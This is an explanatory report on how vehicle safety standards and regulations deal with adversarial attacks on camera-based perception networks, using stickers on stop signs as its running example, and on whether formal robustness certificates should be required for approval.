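ISO (2021) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as technology-agnostic, with a focus on processes and risk management. Engineers list possible attacks, rate the damage and feasibility of each, and choose countermeasures. They would probably rate a printed sticker as feasible, since it takes little equipment. A certificate could support the argument that a sticker of a certain size cannot change the classifier's label for certain images. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, Wooderson (2025) described two companion documents to the standard in preparation,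 one on assurance levels and attack feasibility and one on verification and validation.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition of vehicle approval in the countries that apply it. Its list of threats, as adopted in 2020, includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, with a magnet held near a gearbox sensor as the example. The list has no entry for adversarial examples. Manufacturers must test their countermeasures but don't have to prove that they always work.

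UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), addresses the problem more directly. It leaves most details of information security out of scope but includes physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor. Its scope, as listed on GlobalSpec, also includes operation with misleading sensor data, which arguably covers an altered sign. But the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so the developer still decides how much robustness is enough.

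### Standards for proofs and attack tests

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the standard most directly relevant to certificates. It describes how to model the network mathematically, state the requirement, and then apply a formal method, which returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (ISO, 2023). In one example, a network must recognize a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The changes to the input can be natural or adversarial, and the standard mentions self-driving vehicles as an application.

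The same text warns that a proof about one test image does not extend to other images. It defines a stability criterion as one that holds throughout a stated domain, not only for a set of examples. A developer can easily state the domain for a network with a few physical inputs, such as distance and speed. For a camera, the domain would be every image of, say, a German traffic sign, and nobody has a mathematical description of that set. Certificates for 60% of a test set therefore meet the criterion only within the small region of changes around each certified image, not for German traffic signs as a whole.

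A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods. Under its December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025), testers measure adversarial robustness by attacking test images within a fixed limit and counting how many the network then misclassifies. For such tests, the developer chooses and justifies a maximum failure rate in advance, and a network counts as robust if its failure rate is below that threshold.

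This is empirical robust accuracy, which depends on the strength of the attack. One suggested attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only a single step. A developer who used nothing stronger could approve a network that an attack with more steps would fool. The draft notes that statistical estimates of the chance of failure are not sound in the way that formal verification can be. It also discusses estimates of the smallest harmful change, citing Pal and colleagues' work on localized data, and recommends using such estimates only to compare networks.

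The draft is more demanding about deployment. If a network moves to hardware with different arithmetic, the developer should test it again and, where applicable, must account for reordered calculations. Szász and colleagues used these differences to hide backdoors, and a simple accuracy test on the new hardware would have exposed the backdoor that depended on numerical precision.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the older vehicle safety standards to AI. ISO (2024) explains in the introduction that detailed requirements are not possible because uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast, so each project has to build its own assurance argument. A draft from ISO (2024) lists measures that could support one, including redundancy, robust learning and monitoring. ISO/PAS 8800 also draws on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general report about AI and functional safety whose draft has a subclause on adversarial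 machine learning.

### Approval of automated vehicles

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests and continuous monitoring after sale. The automated vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as requiring a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

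The rules consist of two legal instruments because countries belong to different UN agreements. One is Regulation 185, for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on July 28 and gave member countries six months from its notice to object, so adoption cannot be final before late January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

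The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law. It requires virtual, track and road tests as well as a safety case, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) proposal *ADS* (2026). UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence will satisfy both instruments. That guidance would be a good place to explain how an approval authority should treat a certificate.

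The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 sets an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The target applies to the whole vehicle, and no formula converts it into a certified radius for a camera network. In 2026 the EU added technical requirements for automated valet parking.

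Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit about attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against "adversarial examples". But the Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply this article directly to type-approved vehicles. It only requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments mainly intended to postpone duties for high-risk systems. Such a delay would change little for cars, because the article applies to them only indirectly.

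In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards instead of obtaining type approval, and the federal road safety agency can investigate and order recalls. The agency also collects crash reports from operators of automated vehicles. China approves vehicles before sale, and its mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026. Both countries helped lead the work on the Global Technical Regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *UN Adopts First Global Technical Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

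### A safety-case branch for stop signs

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has evidence of its own. Suppose one branch has to show that stickers on stop signs do not create an unreasonable risk on a vehicle's approved roads. It might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The car finds and crops the sign despite a sticker | Attacks on the detector, test drives past altered signs | Attacks nobody tried |
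| No single sticker up to a stated size changes the right label of a certified image | Patch certificates for randomly chosen recordings | Larger or multiple stickers, images without a certificate |
| The car stays safe if it misses the sign | A map of stop signs, lidar and radar to detect crossing traffic | Signs missing from the map, failures with a common cause |
| The operator learns of altered signs quickly | Comparison of camera readings with the map across the fleet | The first car to arrive |

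The certificate supports only the second row. Annex B of the ISO/PAS 8800 draft suggests adding "assurance claim points" wherever an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence needs further support. The certificate needs claim points of all three kinds.

A safety argument based on the certificate assumes a maximum sticker size. A survey of defaced signs could show how often real stickers exceed that size, but an attacker can print a larger one. The argument also extends the result from certified images to a car's whole approach to a sign, and the manufacturer has to test that step on recorded drives. The certificate serves as the evidence, so it has to apply to the network in the car. PatchCleanser's proof assumes that the same masked image always gets the same label, which may not hold if the car's processor changes the order of its calculations from run to run.

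The rows also depend on each other. Suppose the car receives a certified image in time on 60% of approaches, and the map contains 98% of all stop signs. If the gaps were independent, the car would have neither protection on 0.8% of approaches. But an attacker would pick a sign that is not on the map, such as a temporary one at roadworks, and the car would then have neither protection on 40% of approaches.

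### What companies publish

No manufacturer or operator appears to have published a robustness certificate for a perception network in a commercial vehicle. They mostly publish information about the whole system. Waymo reports its crash record and describes its use of several types of sensor. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each designed to drive the car without the other. This safety argument relies on redundancy, so its strength depends on how rarely both subsystems fail together.

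Safety cases are similarly broad. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit gave the top-level claim of its safety case as "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads". Aurora, which later bought the unit, has published a framework that divides a similar claim into five parts, including proficient driving and a safe response to faults. The published framework gives no measured robustness for Aurora's cameras.

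The word "certified" can also mislead. In January 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified its automotive engineering processes under ISO/SAE 21434. An auditor issues such a certificate after checking how a company works, without proving anything about a neural network's outputs.

Manufacturers keep their commercial networks secret, so outsiders can learn little about them. Even the road tests by Wang and colleagues, in which most stickers failed, are weak evidence of what an attacker with access to the car's software could do.

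### Whether to require a proof

The first argument for requiring formal proofs is that past defences have been broken. If developers choose both the attack and the pass mark, a weak attack makes a network look robust, whereas an approval authority could recompute a certificate itself. According to ISO/IEC 24029-2, statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps performing under varying conditions, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. A legal requirement would also give manufacturers a reason, which few have now, to train networks that are easier to certify.

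The opposing view is that a fixed threshold on a norm would reward the wrong networks. Some of the ways to pass such a threshold would make a car more dangerous:

- A network that never reports a pedestrian is stable at every radius. If 1% of the test images contain a pedestrian, its certified accuracy is 99%.
- Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels before classification can quadruple the certified l2 radius, provided the classifier copes as well with the smaller image. It can also erase a distant pedestrian.
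- Training for a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy, so the car would misread more ordinary images.

A threshold could also create false confidence, because an l2 radius that sounds large may not cover even a slight brightening of the whole image.

These objections rule out a single pixel-norm threshold for camera networks, at least with present methods. They are much weaker against requiring proofs for narrow components, such as a braking controller with two inputs, where engineers can state the whole domain and a verifier can cover it. They do not apply to a disclosure rule, which could require any manufacturer that relies on a certificate to state the threat model, the certified share for each class of object, the arithmetic used, and what the car does when an image has no certificate. The motoring federation FIA expects the UN rules to need continued refinement (*First UN Global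 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026), and a disclosure rule would be a modest addition that requires no new verification technology. It would let an authority see whether the certified share was low for pedestrians even when it was high overall.
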